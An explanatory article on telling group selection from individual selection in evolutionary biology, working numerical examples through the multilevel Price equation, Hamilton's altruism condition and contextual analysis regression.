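# Telling group selection from individual selection: the multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis

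## What it means for selection to act on individuals or on groups

In group selection, a trait becomes more common because groups with more of it leave more descendants than groups with less. In individual selection, a trait becomes more common because individuals that carry it leave more offspring than those that do not. Both processes can act at once in animals that live in herds or colonies, sometimes in opposite directions, and a biologist cannot tell which one is responsible just by watching a trait spread.

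Biologists use two statistical methods to tell group selection from individual selection. The multilevel Price equation divides the change in a trait into a part between groups and a part within them. Contextual analysis uses regression, which fits a line to data, to estimate how much an individual's reproduction depends on its own trait and how much on its group's trait. Both methods require each individual's trait, number of offspring and group, but they do not always give the same answer.

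### Traits, fitness and a few statistics

Ten imaginary monkeys in two groups of five can illustrate the vocabulary. Some call out when they see a predator, and the rest keep silent.

A trait, z, is a measured property of an individual, such as height. Here z is 1 for a monkey that calls and 0 for one that does not. Fitness, w, is the number of descendants an individual leaves over a stated period, here the number of offspring in one generation. Heredity is the resemblance between parents and offspring. For simplicity, each young monkey has one parent and copies its behaviour exactly. Z and W are the average trait and average fitness of a group's members.

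Suppose a monkey leaves one offspring if nobody calls. For each call, the caller leaves one fewer offspring, and each of the other four members of its group leaves two more because they escape. The first group has four callers and the second has one.

| Group | Monkeys | Trait (z) | Fitness (w) | Group mean trait (Z) | Group mean fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 callers | 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
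| First | 1 silent | 0 | 9 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Second | 1 caller | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 4 silent | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Over all ten monkeys, the mean (the ordinary average) of the trait is 0.5 and mean fitness is 4.5. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Every monkey's trait value z is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance of the trait is 0.25.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise together. To calculate it, we multiply each monkey's difference from the mean trait by its difference from the mean fitness, then average the ten products. The result here is 0.15, which is positive because callers leave more offspring on average than silent monkeys. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the trait gives the regression slope, which is the difference in fitness that goes with one unit of trait along the best-fitting straight line. The slope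 here is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, which equals the difference between the five callers' average of 4.8 offspring and the five silent monkeys' average of 4.2.

### The Price equation

George Price had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London. His equation writes the change in a population's mean trait as the sum of two terms:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

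A bar and E both denote an average over the population. The left side is mean fitness times the change in the mean trait from one generation to the next. On the right, Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait among the parents, and Δz is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, also keeps mean fitness on the left. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures each parent's fitness relative to the average, so mean fitness equals one and drops out.

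A parent with fitness w contributes w offspring whose average trait is z + Δz, so the mean trait of the offspring generation is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the parental mean z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). The first two terms on the right are the covariance of w and z.

That covariance is the selection term. Among the monkeys, callers leave 24 of the 45 offspring, so their share rises from 50 to 53.3 per cent. The equation gives the same rise, 0.15 / 4.5 = 0.033. Price showed that the covariance equals the regression slope multiplied by the variance of the trait (0.6 × 0.25). Gardner reads this product as Darwin's basic argument that selection occurs when individuals vary and the variation is correlated with fitness. The formula holds even if the relationship between trait and fitness is not a straight line, because the slope of the best-fitting line multiplied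 by the variance always equals the covariance.

The other piece, E(wΔz), is the transmission term, the part of the change that arises because offspring differ from their parents. It is zero when copying is perfect. Suppose instead that one of every caller's six young in the first group grows up silent. The transmission term is then −0.4, which outweighs the selection term of 0.15. Callers end up with 20 of the 45 places in the next generation, a smaller share than they started with, even though selection favoured calling.

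Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that the transmission term weights each parent's transmission bias by its fitness. A parent without offspring therefore contributes nothing to the term. The next paper in the series, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), gives the example of very sick individuals that would pass on their trait in a badly distorted form if they reproduced, but do not reproduce. The individuals that do reproduce all transmit the trait faithfully, so the transmission term is zero.

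The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* shaped much of the later debate, prefers a different split. His version moves every effect of differences in fitness into the selection term and leaves the transmission term as the plain average of Δz multiplied by mean fitness. Among the monkeys, if the childless caller would have passed on calling no more reliably than the other callers, the selection term falls from 0.15 to 0.125 and the transmission term rises from −0.4 to −0.375. The total is still −0.25. Both splits are algebraically valid, so choosing between them depends on what one thinks "selection" ought to mean.

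The equation has this freedom because it is an identity, true of any parents and offspring by definition. Price offered it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as a treatment of selection in general, and one of his examples concerns students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, which is correct but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is meant to define selection, with prediction left to models that assume more. His defence seems right for the undivided equation, but it does not settle what the parts of the selection term mean once that term is divided between groups and individuals.

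### Altruism and the quarrel over groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines an organism as altruistic when its behaviour increases the expected number of offspring of others and reduces its own. Intentions do not matter, so the sterile workers of an ant colony count as altruists. Vervet monkeys that give alarm calls also count, because the calls warn the group but draw the predator's attention to the caller.

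Definitions of altruism differ on how much fitness the altruist must lose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* distinguishes an absolute loss of fitness from a relative one. The imaginary callers suffer an absolute loss of one offspring per call. If a call also gave the caller the two extra offspring it gives everyone else, the caller would gain one offspring while its silent neighbours gained two. Many biologists would call this relative loss altruism too.

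In the first group, each silent monkey leaves nine offspring and each caller six; in the second, each silent monkey leaves three and each caller none. Yet callers increase as a share of the whole population, because four of the five live in the group with more calls. If the same ten monkeys were rearranged so that one group had three callers and the other two, callers would leave only 16 of the 45 offspring. A call would still harm the caller and help the others in its group by the same amounts, but the groups would differ less, so a call would be less likely to benefit another caller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, altruism can evolve only if those who receive help are more likely than average to be altruists themselves.

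Darwin raised the possibility of group selection in 1871, when he suggested that a tribe with many self-sacrificing members would be victorious over most others. By the middle of the twentieth century, many ecologists assumed that selection works for the good of the group or the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith ended that in the 1960s by arguing that selection among groups is usually weak, because selfish free-riders spread inside a group of altruists faster than groups replace one another. Williams added that biologists should not use group selection to explain what individual selection can explain. Kin selection, in which a gene for helping spreads because relatives carry copies of it, became the standard account of altruism. From the 1970s, new models and experiments revived group selection in a more modest form, as one force acting alongside selection within groups, and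 critics replied that the new models were kin selection models written in different notation. The argument continues. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 modelling studies, of which 68 discussed whether such rival accounts are equivalent; 39 of the 68 took a mixed or case-dependent position, and only three rejected equivalence outright. In *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a survey of undergraduate biology textbooks, two thirds of the passages on the controversy did not support multilevel selection. But the revival changed the question biologists face, because if selection can act within groups and between them at the same time, they have to measure how strong each force is in a particular population.

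### Two kinds of multilevel selection

To measure selection on groups, biologists must first define a group's fitness. Damuth and Heisler pointed out in 1988 that biologists had been using two definitions. In multilevel selection of the first kind, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave. In multilevel selection of the second kind, it is the number of offspring groups the group produces.

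The first group of monkeys has a fitness of 6.6 in the first sense. If its many young stay together until the troop splits in two, it has a fitness of 2 in the second sense. If the young scatter and join existing troops, the group founds no new group, so its fitness in the second sense is zero, although W is still 6.6.

The first notion is for explaining why a trait of individuals, such as calling, becomes more common in a population that happens to live in groups, and the second is for explaining why one sort of group becomes more common. Pigliucci (2010), in *Okasha's evolution and the levels of selection*, gives an example of the second from late Cretaceous molluscs. The groups are whole species, and the trait is the size of a species' geographic range, which no single mollusc has. He also reports Okasha's suggestion that a major evolutionary transition, such as the origin of multicellular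 organisms, begins as selection of the first kind and becomes the second once the groups themselves reproduce.

Not everyone accepts such a sharp distinction. Gardner has proposed measuring a group's fitness by its expected long-term genetic contribution to later generations, which would remove the need to choose between counting individuals and counting groups, and Bourrat agrees for some cases. Others compute fitness both ways. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, which simulates altruists gathering into colonies, treats the two measures as descriptive statistics, each of a different but well-defined property.

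The dispute over the multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis is almost entirely about the first kind. Bourrat observes that contextual analysis was built only for this kind, since it explains the fitness of individuals and treats the group as part of their surroundings.

### One data set, two answers

Two biologists can analyze the table of monkeys without making an arithmetic error and still disagree about whether there was any group selection. One uses the multilevel Price equation to divide the covariance of 0.15 into a part between the groups and a part within them. The other uses contextual analysis to fit fitness to two variables at once, a monkey's own trait z and its group's mean trait Z, and uses the slope for Z to measure the strength of group selection. Each can add up the parts to recover the same total.

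If speed protects only the deer that has it, herds with more fast deer have higher average survival. Under the multilevel Price equation, this difference counts as selection between herds. Under contextual analysis it does not, because the speed of a deer's herd doesn't affect its survival once its own speed is taken into account. The methods disagree in the opposite direction when every group has the same average number of offspring per member, for example because food is short, and an animal can gain only by outcompeting its companions. There is then no selection between groups under the multilevel Price equation, but there is a group effect under contextual analysis, because the same animal would do better among weaker companions.

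Okasha sides with contextual analysis about the deer and with the Price equation about the equal groups. Bourrat thinks both methods misdescribe the causes in the second case. Gardner thinks contextual analysis does not measure group selection in any traditional sense, because fitness still belongs to the individual. Pigliucci quotes Okasha's view of the two methods, that "at most one of them can constitute a correct causal decomposition", but doubts that either can unless the biologist already knows from another source what caused the differences in fitness.

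## Dividing evolutionary change between levels with the Price equation

In the Price equation, a parent can be a whole group as well as a single animal. The group's trait is the average trait of its members, its fitness is their average fitness, and its offspring are all the young that its members leave. Biologists obtain the multilevel Price equation by applying the equation twice, first to a population of groups and then to the members inside each group.

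Price published this step in 1972, in a form that *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* calls cryptic. W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who had founded the theory of kin selection, developed it in *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man* (1975), and nearly all later work on group selection goes back to those two papers. Hamilton's argument starts from a problem in Darwin's remarks on self-sacrificing tribes. In a passage reprinted in *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (Histories of Ecology, 2011), he credits Darwin with seeing that selection within a tribe works against self-sacrifice and with leaving the problem open.

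### Using the equation twice

Suppose for now that all groups have the same number of members. Treating each group as one parent, with trait Z and fitness W, gives

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

The covariance and the average E are taken over groups. ΔZ is the average trait value of all the offspring that a group's members leave, minus the group's own average. Offspring count toward their parent's group even if they move away.

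The last term still needs an explanation, because a group's average can change for two reasons. Its members may differ in how many offspring they leave, or the offspring may differ from their parents. But each group is also a small population of individuals, so the Price equation applies inside it:

W ΔZ = Covg(w, z) + Eg(w Δz)

Here the letter g marks a covariance or an average over the members of one group. The left side is exactly the quantity that the first equation averages over groups, so the second equation can replace it there:

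w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covg(w, z)] + E[Eg(w Δz)]

The first term on the right is the between-group term, the covariance between mean trait and mean fitness across groups. The second is the within-group term, the average across groups of the covariance between trait and fitness within each group. The third is the transmission term, which is the same as in the undivided equation because averaging over the members of each group and then over the groups gives the average over the whole population. The between-group and within-group terms therefore add up to the ordinary covariance of fitness and trait in the whole population.

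Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, generalizes from the substitution that change during transmission at one level is itself an evolutionary event one level down, with its own selection and transmission. A biologist studying individuals may therefore record as selection what a biologist studying groups records as an imperfect resemblance between a group and its descendants.

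### Eight members in two groups

Suppose eight individuals are split into two groups of four. Carriers have a trait (z = 1) and non-carriers lack it (z = 0). Each offspring has one parent and the same value of z as that parent.

| Group | Members | Trait (z) | Fitness (w) | Group mean trait (Z) | Group mean fitness (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 carriers | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| A | 1 non-carrier | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
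| B | 1 carrier | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| B | 3 non-carriers | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The population has a mean trait of 0.5 and a mean fitness of 3.5. Group A is 0.25 above the mean in trait and 1.75 above it in fitness, and group B is below both means by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is therefore 0.25 × 1.75 = 0.4375 in each group, so the between-group term, which is the average of these products, is +0.4375.

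Inside group A, each carrier is 0.25 above the group's mean trait and 0.25 below its mean fitness, which gives a product of −0.0625. The non-carrier is 0.75 below the mean trait and 0.75 above the mean fitness, which gives −0.5625. The four products sum to −0.75, so their average, the covariance, is −0.1875. Group B has one carrier and three non-carriers but the same covariance, so the within-group term is also −0.1875.

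The sum is 0.25, which matches a direct count of offspring. Carriers leave 16 of the 28, so their share rises from 0.5 to 0.571, and mean fitness times this change is 3.5 × 0.0714 = 0.25. The terms add up correctly only if each covariance is calculated by dividing the sum of the products by the number of members. Most statistical software divides by one less than that number, which would make the within-group term −0.25 and the total wrong.

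The same caution applies to calculating from the printed formulas. Where *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* writes out the transmission term within a group, it adds up the members' contributions without multiplying each by the member's share of the group. With four members, the result would be four times too large.

### Why carriers gain overall while losing in both groups

| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
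|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers among parents | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Carriers among offspring | 15 of 21 (71%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

Carriers become rarer among the descendants of both groups but more common in the population as a whole. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every part of a population can reverse when the parts are pooled, if the parts differ in size or come to differ.

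The carriers' share of the population is the average of their shares in the two groups, weighted by group size. Both parent groups have four members, so the average of 75 and 25 per cent is 50 per cent. Group A produces three quarters of the offspring, so the carriers' share among the offspring is three quarters of 71.4 plus one quarter of 14.3, or 57.1 per cent. Their share falls within both groups but rises overall because the group with more carriers produces more of the offspring. If each group had produced half of the offspring, the carriers' share would have fallen to 43 per cent.

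Dividing each term by mean fitness gives a change in the carriers' share. The between-group term becomes a rise of 12.5 percentage points, which is what would occur if A supplied three quarters of the offspring and B one quarter, but neither group's composition changed. The within-group term becomes a fall of 5.4 points.

These amounts depend on a convention. Okasha's alternative split, which leaves differences in fitness out of the transmission term, can also apply to groups. In this version, the composition of both groups first changes while they contribute equally, and carriers lose 7.1 points. Group A then contributes more, with its new composition, and carriers gain 14.3 points. Both methods give a total rise of 7.1 points and the same signs for the two parts. But the change attributed to group selection is 12.5 points under the first method and 14.3 under Okasha's, so a biologist who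 reports such a figure has to state which method produced it.

The gain also may not last. Suppose the two groups' descendants never mix, and each individual's fitness is always eight times the fraction of carriers in its group, minus one if it is a carrier, and never below zero. This rule reproduces the numbers in the table. Carriers then rise to 63 per cent in the second generation, but by then descendants of group A make up nearly the whole population. Almost no difference between groups is left for selection to act on, while carriers continue to decline within A. By the sixth generation they are at 44 per cent, below where they began.

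The Price equation could not have produced this forecast without the added rule. Frank explains that it gives the average trait of the next generation but not that generation's covariance, which one would need to apply the equation again. Any method that starts from the same information has this limitation, so he attributes it to the assumptions, not to a defect in the equation.

A lasting increase usually requires a process that keeps making new groups that differ from one another. In *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) describe bacterial communities that continually form, grow and disappear. They find that the share of cooperating cells across a set of these communities can rise for a time even though cooperating lowers a cell's own fitness.

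### How different the groups have to be

Each covariance equals a regression slope multiplied by a variance, and Hamilton used this to find out when altruism spreads. In the example, the slope of group mean fitness on group mean trait is 7 and the variance of the group means is 0.0625, so the between-group term is 0.4375. (This slope is not the group coefficient of contextual analysis, which holds the individual's own trait fixed.) Inside each group, carriers leave one offspring fewer than non-carriers, so the slope is −1. The variance within groups is 0.1875, which makes the within-group term −0.1875. The between-group slope is seven times as steep as the within-group slope, but the between-group term is only a little more than twice the size of the within-group term, because three quarters of the variance lies within groups.

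Hamilton's model makes the role of the variances exact. Khan describes it in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a commentary with the same title as Hamilton's paper. Individuals reproduce asexually and live in groups of n. An altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds a total of K units, split equally among the other members of its group. Altruists make up a fraction q of the population, and non-altruists make up the remaining p = 1 − q.

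One more altruist in a group raises the group's total fitness by K − k, so the slope between groups is K − k. Within a group, an altruist's fitness is lower than a non-altruist's by the cost k plus K/(n − 1), the help that the altruist gives to each other member but does not receive itself. The slope within groups is therefore −k − K/(n − 1).

Hamilton first considered groups that form at random, an idea he took from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Members scatter when they mature and join new groups without regard to who is an altruist. On average, the variance between groups is then pq/n and the variance within them is pq(1 − 1/n). Multiplying each variance by its slope and adding the results gives

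w̄ Δq = −kpq

K has dropped out, so altruists decline at a rate that depends only on their own loss, k, however much good they do. Random groups differ by chance, and those with more altruists leave more offspring, but altruists' losses within their groups always exceed that advantage by k.

Now suppose that altruists tend to live with altruists. Hamilton measured this with F, the correlation between the traits of two members picked at random from the same group. As F increases, variance moves from within groups to between them, and at F = 1 each group consists of only one type, so selection within groups has nothing to work on. The two terms then add up to

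w̄ Δq = pq(KF − k)

and altruists increase if K/k is greater than 1/F. If two members of a group have a correlation of one half, an act of altruism has to give others more than twice what it costs the altruist. If the correlation is one tenth, it has to give more than ten times the cost.

We can test the formula on the ten monkeys. A call costs the caller one offspring and gives two to each of four companions, so k = 1 and K = 8. With four callers in one group and one in the other, F is 0.2. Calling spreads because the benefit is eight times the cost, more than the required five. The formula gives 0.25 × (8 × 0.2 − 1) = 0.15, the covariance already calculated. With three callers in one group and two in the other, F is −0.2, since a caller's companions are less likely than average to be callers. The formula then gives −0.65, which matches the fall in callers to 16 of the 45 offspring.

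In the eight-member example, by contrast, the fitness values fit a rule under which every carrier gives two offspring to each member of its group, itself included, and loses one of its own. A carrier therefore gains one offspring from its own trait, and each companion gains two. In Hamilton's notation, k is −1. F is exactly zero, so groups A and B differ only as much as randomly formed groups of four would on average. The trait still spreads, and the formula gives the correct total, −(−1) × 0.25 = 0.25. A positive between-group term alongside a negative within-group term therefore doesn't prove that carriers lose fitness in absolute terms, because a relative loss can produce the same signs.

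Hamilton did not think F had to come from kinship. In another passage that Histories of Ecology reprints, he describes kinship as just one way for altruists' help to reach other altruists, and he considers his inclusive fitness approach more general than either kin selection or group selection. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely their genes match its own. It applies even where there are no distinct groups, for example in a continuous population whose members do not move far, so neighbours tend to be relatives.

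### Three levels and more

What remains in the transmission term after two levels can be divided again in the same way. Suppose the members of each group live in pairs, with {1,1} and {1,0} in group A, and {1,0} and {0,0} in group B. Each individual keeps its fitness from the table.

| Group | Pair | Pair mean trait | Pair mean fitness | Covariance inside the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1,1} | 1 | 5 | 0 |
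| A | {1,0} | 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.25 |
| B | {1,0} | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| B | {0,0} | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The term between groups A and B is still +0.4375. Inside each group, the pair with more carriers has the lower mean fitness, and the covariance between the pairs is −0.0625. The average covariance inside pairs is −0.125. Introducing pairs has split the old within-group term of −0.1875 into these last two terms, and the total is still 0.25.

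The procedure is the same for four or five levels. To add a level, we apply the equation to the smallest units so far, replace their transmission term with a covariance among their parts plus a new transmission term, and average over all the units above. Frank notes that this can continue until no change occurs during transmission, and that the choice of subgroups is arbitrary.

Because of that freedom, a nonzero term for a level shows only that units at that level differ in both trait and fitness, not that the units affect fitness. In the example, the term between pairs is −0.0625 whichever carrier of group A shares a pair with the non-carrier. Yet living in pairs has no effect on anyone, because the fitness values were taken from the table before the pairs were formed.

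When its units matter biologically, the expansion can solve problems that are otherwise hard to understand. Frank applies it to the sex ratio. Hamilton had studied species in which the offspring of several mothers mate with one another in the neighbourhood where they were born, so brothers compete for the same mates. A neighbourhood leaves the most grandoffspring if its mothers produce mostly daughters, since a few sons can fertilize them all, so selection between neighbourhoods favours fewer sons. But a mother who produces more sons than her neighbours gains a larger share of the matings, so selection within neighbourhoods favours more sons.

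Let r be the proportion of sons that a mother produces and r′ the average proportion in her neighbourhood. Average fitness in the neighbourhood, counted in grandoffspring, is 2(1 − r′), so its slope on r′ is −2. A mother's own fitness is (1 − r) through her daughters plus r(1 − r′)/r′ through her sons, because there are (1 − r′)/r′ daughters for each son. With r′ held fixed, its slope on r is (1 − 2r′)/r′, which is positive as long as sons are in the minority. Multiply each slope by the genetic variance at its level, and the two terms cancel when

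r = ½ × (1 − the share of genetic variance that lies between neighbourhoods)

If neighbourhoods do not differ genetically, mothers should produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, the ratio that the geneticist R. A. Fisher had derived for ordinary populations. If pairs of mothers settle at random, half of the variance lies between neighbourhoods and the stable proportion of sons is one quarter. Frank shows that the share of variance between neighbourhoods equals the relatedness of neighbours in kin selection theory, so the calculation is the same whether a biologist attributes the shortage of sons to group selection or to kinship.

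The expansion also works below the level of the individual. Khan recounts Hamilton's point that it can be shifted down a level, so that the covariance term represents selection among individuals and the remaining term represents events inside the genome. One such event is meiotic drive, in which one version of a gene gets into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs. Driving genes can spread while harming the animals that carry them, just as non-carriers spread within groups A and B while lowering the average fitness there. Frank's paper on selection versus transmission applies the same reasoning to early cells, to groups of related species, and to parasites that evolve inside one host before infecting the next.

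The levels do not have to be physical containers. For example, Aguilar and Akçay used the multilevel equation to separate genetic from cultural factors (cited in LaGatta's 2022 *The Mathematics of Evolution*, which extends Price's work).

Arnold and Fristrup (1982), in *The Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, extended the equation to species. Alleles (versions of a gene), individuals and species all reproduce or branch, persist for some time and pass on characteristics, so expanded Price equations can describe selection among any of them. Arnold and Fristrup also point out that choosing a single measure of evolutionary change restricts the ways in which selection at other levels can appear. In the eight-member example, the measure is the average trait over individuals. If group A's descendants formed three new groups and group B's formed only one, no term in the equation would change.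 Detecting that difference would require studying multilevel selection of the second kind.

### Unequal, open and overlapping groups

Real groups usually differ in size, so the equation needs weights. Hamilton's version weights each group by its share of the population, both in the covariance between groups and in the average of the covariances within them. The population means must also be taken over individuals, not groups.

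Suppose that group B has eight members instead of four, two carriers with a fitness of 1 and six non-carriers with a fitness of 2. Its carrier frequency is still 0.25 and its mean fitness is still 1.75, but it now contains two thirds of the population. With weights of one third and two thirds, the between-group term is 0.389 and the within-group term is still −0.1875, for a sum of 0.201. A count of offspring gives the same result, since carriers go from 5 of 12 parents to 17 of 35 offspring, and mean fitness times this change in frequency is 0.201. Without the weights, the sum would be 0.25, which is the result for groups of equal size.

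Migration between groups doesn't complicate the calculation, because the equation assigns offspring to the group their parents lived in. Sexual reproduction makes the calculation harder, because an offspring's mother and father may live in different groups. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* handles such cases by assigning a fraction of the descendant to each ancestor.

Newcomers from outside the population have no ancestors in it, so the standard equation leaves them out. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added a term for them in 2009, which *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* presents in a simplified form. If newcomers make up a fraction of the next generation, the ordinary terms are multiplied by the remaining fraction, and the new term is the newcomers' fraction multiplied by the difference between their average trait and the parents'. Suppose seven non-carriers join the 28 offspring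 in the example, making up a fifth of the new total. The ordinary rise of 7.1 points shrinks to four fifths of that, or 5.7 points, and the new term subtracts a fifth of 50 points, or 10 points. Carriers fall from 50 to 45.7 per cent, although selection favoured them. If a biologist mistook the newcomers for offspring of group B, that group would appear to have a mean fitness of 3.5 instead of 1.75, and the between-group term would be half its true size.

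Overlapping groups are a more serious difficulty, because the substitution assumes that every individual belongs to one group and every group to one larger unit. An animal that divides its time between two groups can count as half a member of each, and the terms still add up to the real change as long as its shares sum to one. If it counts as a full member of both, the population total includes it twice, and the terms may not add up to the real change.

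Sometimes the levels cut across each other. For example, the eight animals might spend the summer in groups A and B and the winter in pairs, each with one member from A and one from B. A carrier from A joins the carrier from B, and A's other three members join B's three non-carriers. The winter pairs have mean traits of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and mean fitnesses of 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4. The term between pairs is −0.125 and the term within pairs is +0.375. Their sum is 0.25, the same as in summer, but the signs are reversed, so selection between units appears to favour carriers in summer and work against them in winter. The substitution also cannot continue from the summer groups down to the winter pairs, because no pair lies inside a single group.

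## Contextual analysis: a regression on individual and group traits

The multilevel Price equation divides selection among whatever units a biologist chooses, even units that have no effect on their members, such as the arbitrary pairs inside groups A and B. Contextual analysis instead tests whether the group affects its members, that is, whether two individuals with the same trait leave different numbers of offspring when they live in different groups.

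### From neighbourhoods to natural selection

Sociologists used the method first, to separate the effect of a person's own circumstances from that of the people nearby. For example, children from poor families may do badly at school because their own families are poor, because most families in the neighbourhood are poor, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing equally poor children in different neighbourhoods, but not by comparing the average marks of rich and poor neighbourhoods.

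Biologists had a similar problem with traits that vary together. Suppose large birds survive the winter better than small ones and also have longer beaks. The survivors will have longer beaks than average even if beak length doesn't affect survival. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed regressing fitness on all the measured traits at once. Each slope, which they called a selection gradient, estimates how fitness changes with one trait among individuals that are alike in the others.

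Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, combined the two ideas by treating a group's average trait as one more trait of each member. An animal's traits then include both its own height and the average height of its herd, and either can affect how many offspring it leaves.

The two effects can have opposite signs. In *Plant cooperation*, Dudley (2015) describes dense stands of plants in which a taller plant gets more light and shades its neighbours. Taller plants therefore have higher fitness than shorter ones in the same stand, but plants in short stands do better than plants in tall stands.

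### What each coefficient holds fixed

The regression is

w = a + b1 z + b2 Z + e

The constant a is the predicted fitness when both traits are zero, and e is the error, the part of an individual's fitness that the rest of the formula does not predict. The regression uses the values of a, b1 and b2 that minimize the average squared error. Each individual is one observation, so larger groups get more weight.

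The individual coefficient, b1, is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals whose own traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same mean trait. The group coefficient, b2, is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals with the same trait whose group means differ by one unit.

In the eight-member example, a carrier leaves one fewer offspring than a non-carrier in the same group, so b1 is −1. A non-carrier leaves six offspring in group A and two in group B, and a carrier leaves five and one. Both types therefore leave four more offspring in group A, where Z is 0.5 higher, so b2 is 4/0.5 = 8. With a = 0, the formula gives the fitness of all eight members exactly.

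The coefficient b1 compares carriers with non-carriers in groups that have equal numbers of carriers, so the non-carrier has one more carrier among its companions than the carrier has. A negative b1 therefore does not mean that a carrier would do better without the trait, which in this example adds one offspring to its bearer's own total.

The same effect makes b1 equal to −3 among the ten monkeys, although calling reduces the caller's own number of offspring by only one. Dudley treats the individual component as the trait's effect on its bearer and the group component as its effect on others. That interpretation works well in large groups, where one individual hardly changes the average, but it can fail in small ones. To measure the effect on the bearer alone, a biologist can replace Z with the average of the other members. This is called the neighbour approach.

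### From slopes to evolutionary change

The regression describes fitness in one generation. To find out what it implies for evolution, we can substitute its formula for w into the covariance of fitness and trait:

Cov(w, z) = b1 Var(z) + b2 Cov(Z, z) + Cov(e, z)

Var stands for variance. The constant a has disappeared because it does not vary with anything. The last term is zero because least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression.

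The middle term becomes simpler too. An individual's trait is its group's mean plus its own deviation from that mean, and the deviations in each group average zero. They therefore contribute nothing to the covariance with Z, and Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z), calculated over individuals. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the covariance of fitness and trait is the whole evolutionary change, and

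w̄ Δz̄ = b1 Var(z) + b2 Var(Z)

When transmission is imperfect, the transmission term E(w Δz) has to be added to the right side, as in the undivided Price equation.

In the eight-member example, Var(z) is 0.25 and Var(Z) is 0.0625. The individual contribution is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25, and the group contribution is 8 × 0.0625 = +0.5. Their sum is 0.25, which agrees with the count of offspring. Dividing by the mean fitness of 3.5 gives an individual contribution of −7.1 percentage points and a group contribution of +14.3. Okasha's alternative split of the Price equation gave the same two figures by coincidence, but the two methods give different figures for the monkeys.

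### Why the two methods divide the total differently

The Price terms for the same eight individuals were different, and averaging the regression over the members of each group shows why. The average of z in a group is Z, so

W = a + (b1 + b2) Z + the group's average error

The average errors are uncorrelated with Z, so the slope of group mean fitness on group mean trait is exactly b1 + b2, which is 7 here. Within a group, Z is the same for everyone, so the slope depends only on b1. Multiplying each slope by the trait variance at its level gives the two Price terms.

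| Method | Individual or within-group part | Group or between-group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | b1 Var(z) = −0.25 | b2 Var(Z) = +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Multilevel Price equation | b1 [Var(z) − Var(Z)] = −0.1875 | (b1 + b2) Var(Z) = +0.4375 | 0.25 |

The two methods assign b1 Var(Z), which is −0.0625, to different levels of selection. Each carrier leaves one offspring fewer than a non-carrier in the same group, which reduces the average fitness of a group with many carriers. The Price equation includes that reduction in the difference between groups, while contextual analysis counts it as an individual effect.

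The formulas also show that the two methods disagree most in two cases. If b2 is zero, as when only a deer's own speed protects it, contextual analysis finds no group effect, but the Price between-group term can still be as large as b1 Var(Z). If b1 and b2 sum to zero, as when every group has the same output, the Price term is zero but contextual analysis still finds a group effect.

Both methods use the same information. The coefficient b1 equals the slope within groups, and b2 equals the slope between groups minus the slope within them, here 7 − (−1) = 8. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, shows that these formulas also work for groups of unequal size.

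### Competing accounts or one equation

Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, treats the methods as competing accounts of what group selection is. On the Price account, group selection requires a nonzero simple slope of fitness on Z (here 7), which ignores each individual's own trait. On the contextual account, it requires a nonzero partial slope b2 (here 8), which holds that trait fixed. He regards both conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because group selection is a causal process and no statistic can establish a cause by itself.

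Okasha's main argument for the partial slope is the one that led Lande and Arnold to use it. A trait that helps only its bearer, like a deer's speed, makes fitness rise with the group average even when the group has no effect. Okasha also argues that the effects of groups on individual fitness were always central to the debate, because biologists wanted group selection to explain altruism, which affects others in the group.

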